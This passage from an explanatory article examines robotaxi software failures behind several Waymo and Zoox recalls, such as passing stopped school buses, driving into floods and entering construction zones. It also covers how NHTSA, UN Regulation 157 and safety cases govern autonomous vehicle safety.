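Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this behaviour, so a crash record would not have revealed it. A checker that tested only for collisions could also have accepted these plans, because driving past a stopped bus is illegal even when no child is in the road. Waymo's validation layer is also meant to check plans against traffic law. The recall report does not mention the layer, so it is unclear whether the layer lacked the rule, misapplied it or used the same wrong prediction.

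Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, but incidents with school buses continued. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin, including two in January 2026, and has not yet determined the probable cause. In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the fix had been adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The later incidents may therefore have a different cause.

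### Slowing for a flood that required a stop

The clearest case of a correct detection followed by a wrong decision occurred on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but drove on.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) similarly says the defect could cause the car to slow for such water on faster roads but not stop. A collision check against other road users wouldn't help here. The planner needs a minimum level of certainty that a road is passable before it continues, and a safe place to stop if that level isn't met.

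Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. When it filed the report in May, it was still developing a permanent remedy for the 3,791 vehicles. Restricting where cars drive reduces risk without improving the planner, which is another reason not to judge a planner by its crash rate.

### When the cause is mixed

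Other failures are harder to assign to one part of the system. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes, which may have occurred together. The software may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, a planning error, or failed to recognise the construction zone, a perception error.

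Waymo suspended freeway driving, changed the recognition and the priorities, and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. It began returning to freeways on 25 June. In November, it recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles because cars had again entered closed freeway lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California had barred the cars from its freeways days earlier (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

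The other November recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. In August, Waymo had given a police officer's hand signals as its example of a situation where vision-language models become crucial. It isn't public whether that model misread the signals, produced its output too late, or produced a correct output that the planner did not use.

Zoox, another robotaxi company, had a failure in prediction, the step between perception and planning. One of its empty cars collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas in April 2025, without injuries. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* says the cause was that, above 40 mph, the Zoox car might make an "inaccurately confident prediction" about another vehicle and then be unable to avoid it. Any planner that prepares for only one predicted future can fail in this way.

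### What regulators ask for

The rules behind these cases do not require a mathematical proof. Much of the US federal system applies after the cars are on the road, when companies report crashes, NHTSA investigates possible defects, and manufacturers recall and repair vehicles. In a letter acknowledging a recall, NHTSA reminds the manufacturer that it may not sell a vehicle or put it on the market until it has remedied any safety defect it has reported.

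A robotaxi company can carry out a recall through a software update. Waymo, which owns its cars and updates their software itself, finished the school-bus update on 17 November 2025, before it decided on 2 December to conduct a recall. It filed the report on 10 December.

Under NHTSA's original crash-reporting order of 2021, a company had to report even a car that scraped its underside while entering a parking lot. A 2025 amendment brought the threshold for property damage closer to the one for human drivers, which makes comparisons easier. IIHS still considers the system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars, partly because companies don't have to report their mileage.

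UN Regulation No. 157 sets requirements that automated lane keeping systems must meet before a car goes on sale in countries that apply it. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To check this, the approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety documentation and has the car tested on a track and on public roads. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must slow down and stop. The manufacturer does not have to prove that this fallback manoeuvre will always be free of collisions.

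A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is broader than a proof or a set of test results. Before Waymo releases a driving system, it prepares a safety case that describes the system, its validation methods and the test results. Waymo aims to show an "absence of unreasonable risk", which leaves room for judgement about what is reasonable. Waymo (2025) has published the criteria it uses, partly to help officials and the public understand what "safe enough" means.

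A proof like Pek and Althoff's could be part of a safety case, but the company would also need evidence that the proof's assumptions hold on real roads. The safety case also has to cover how the parts of the software work together after each update. In the school-bus recall, the rule about clearing the way had been in Waymo's software for some time and caused the problem only after a change to prediction.
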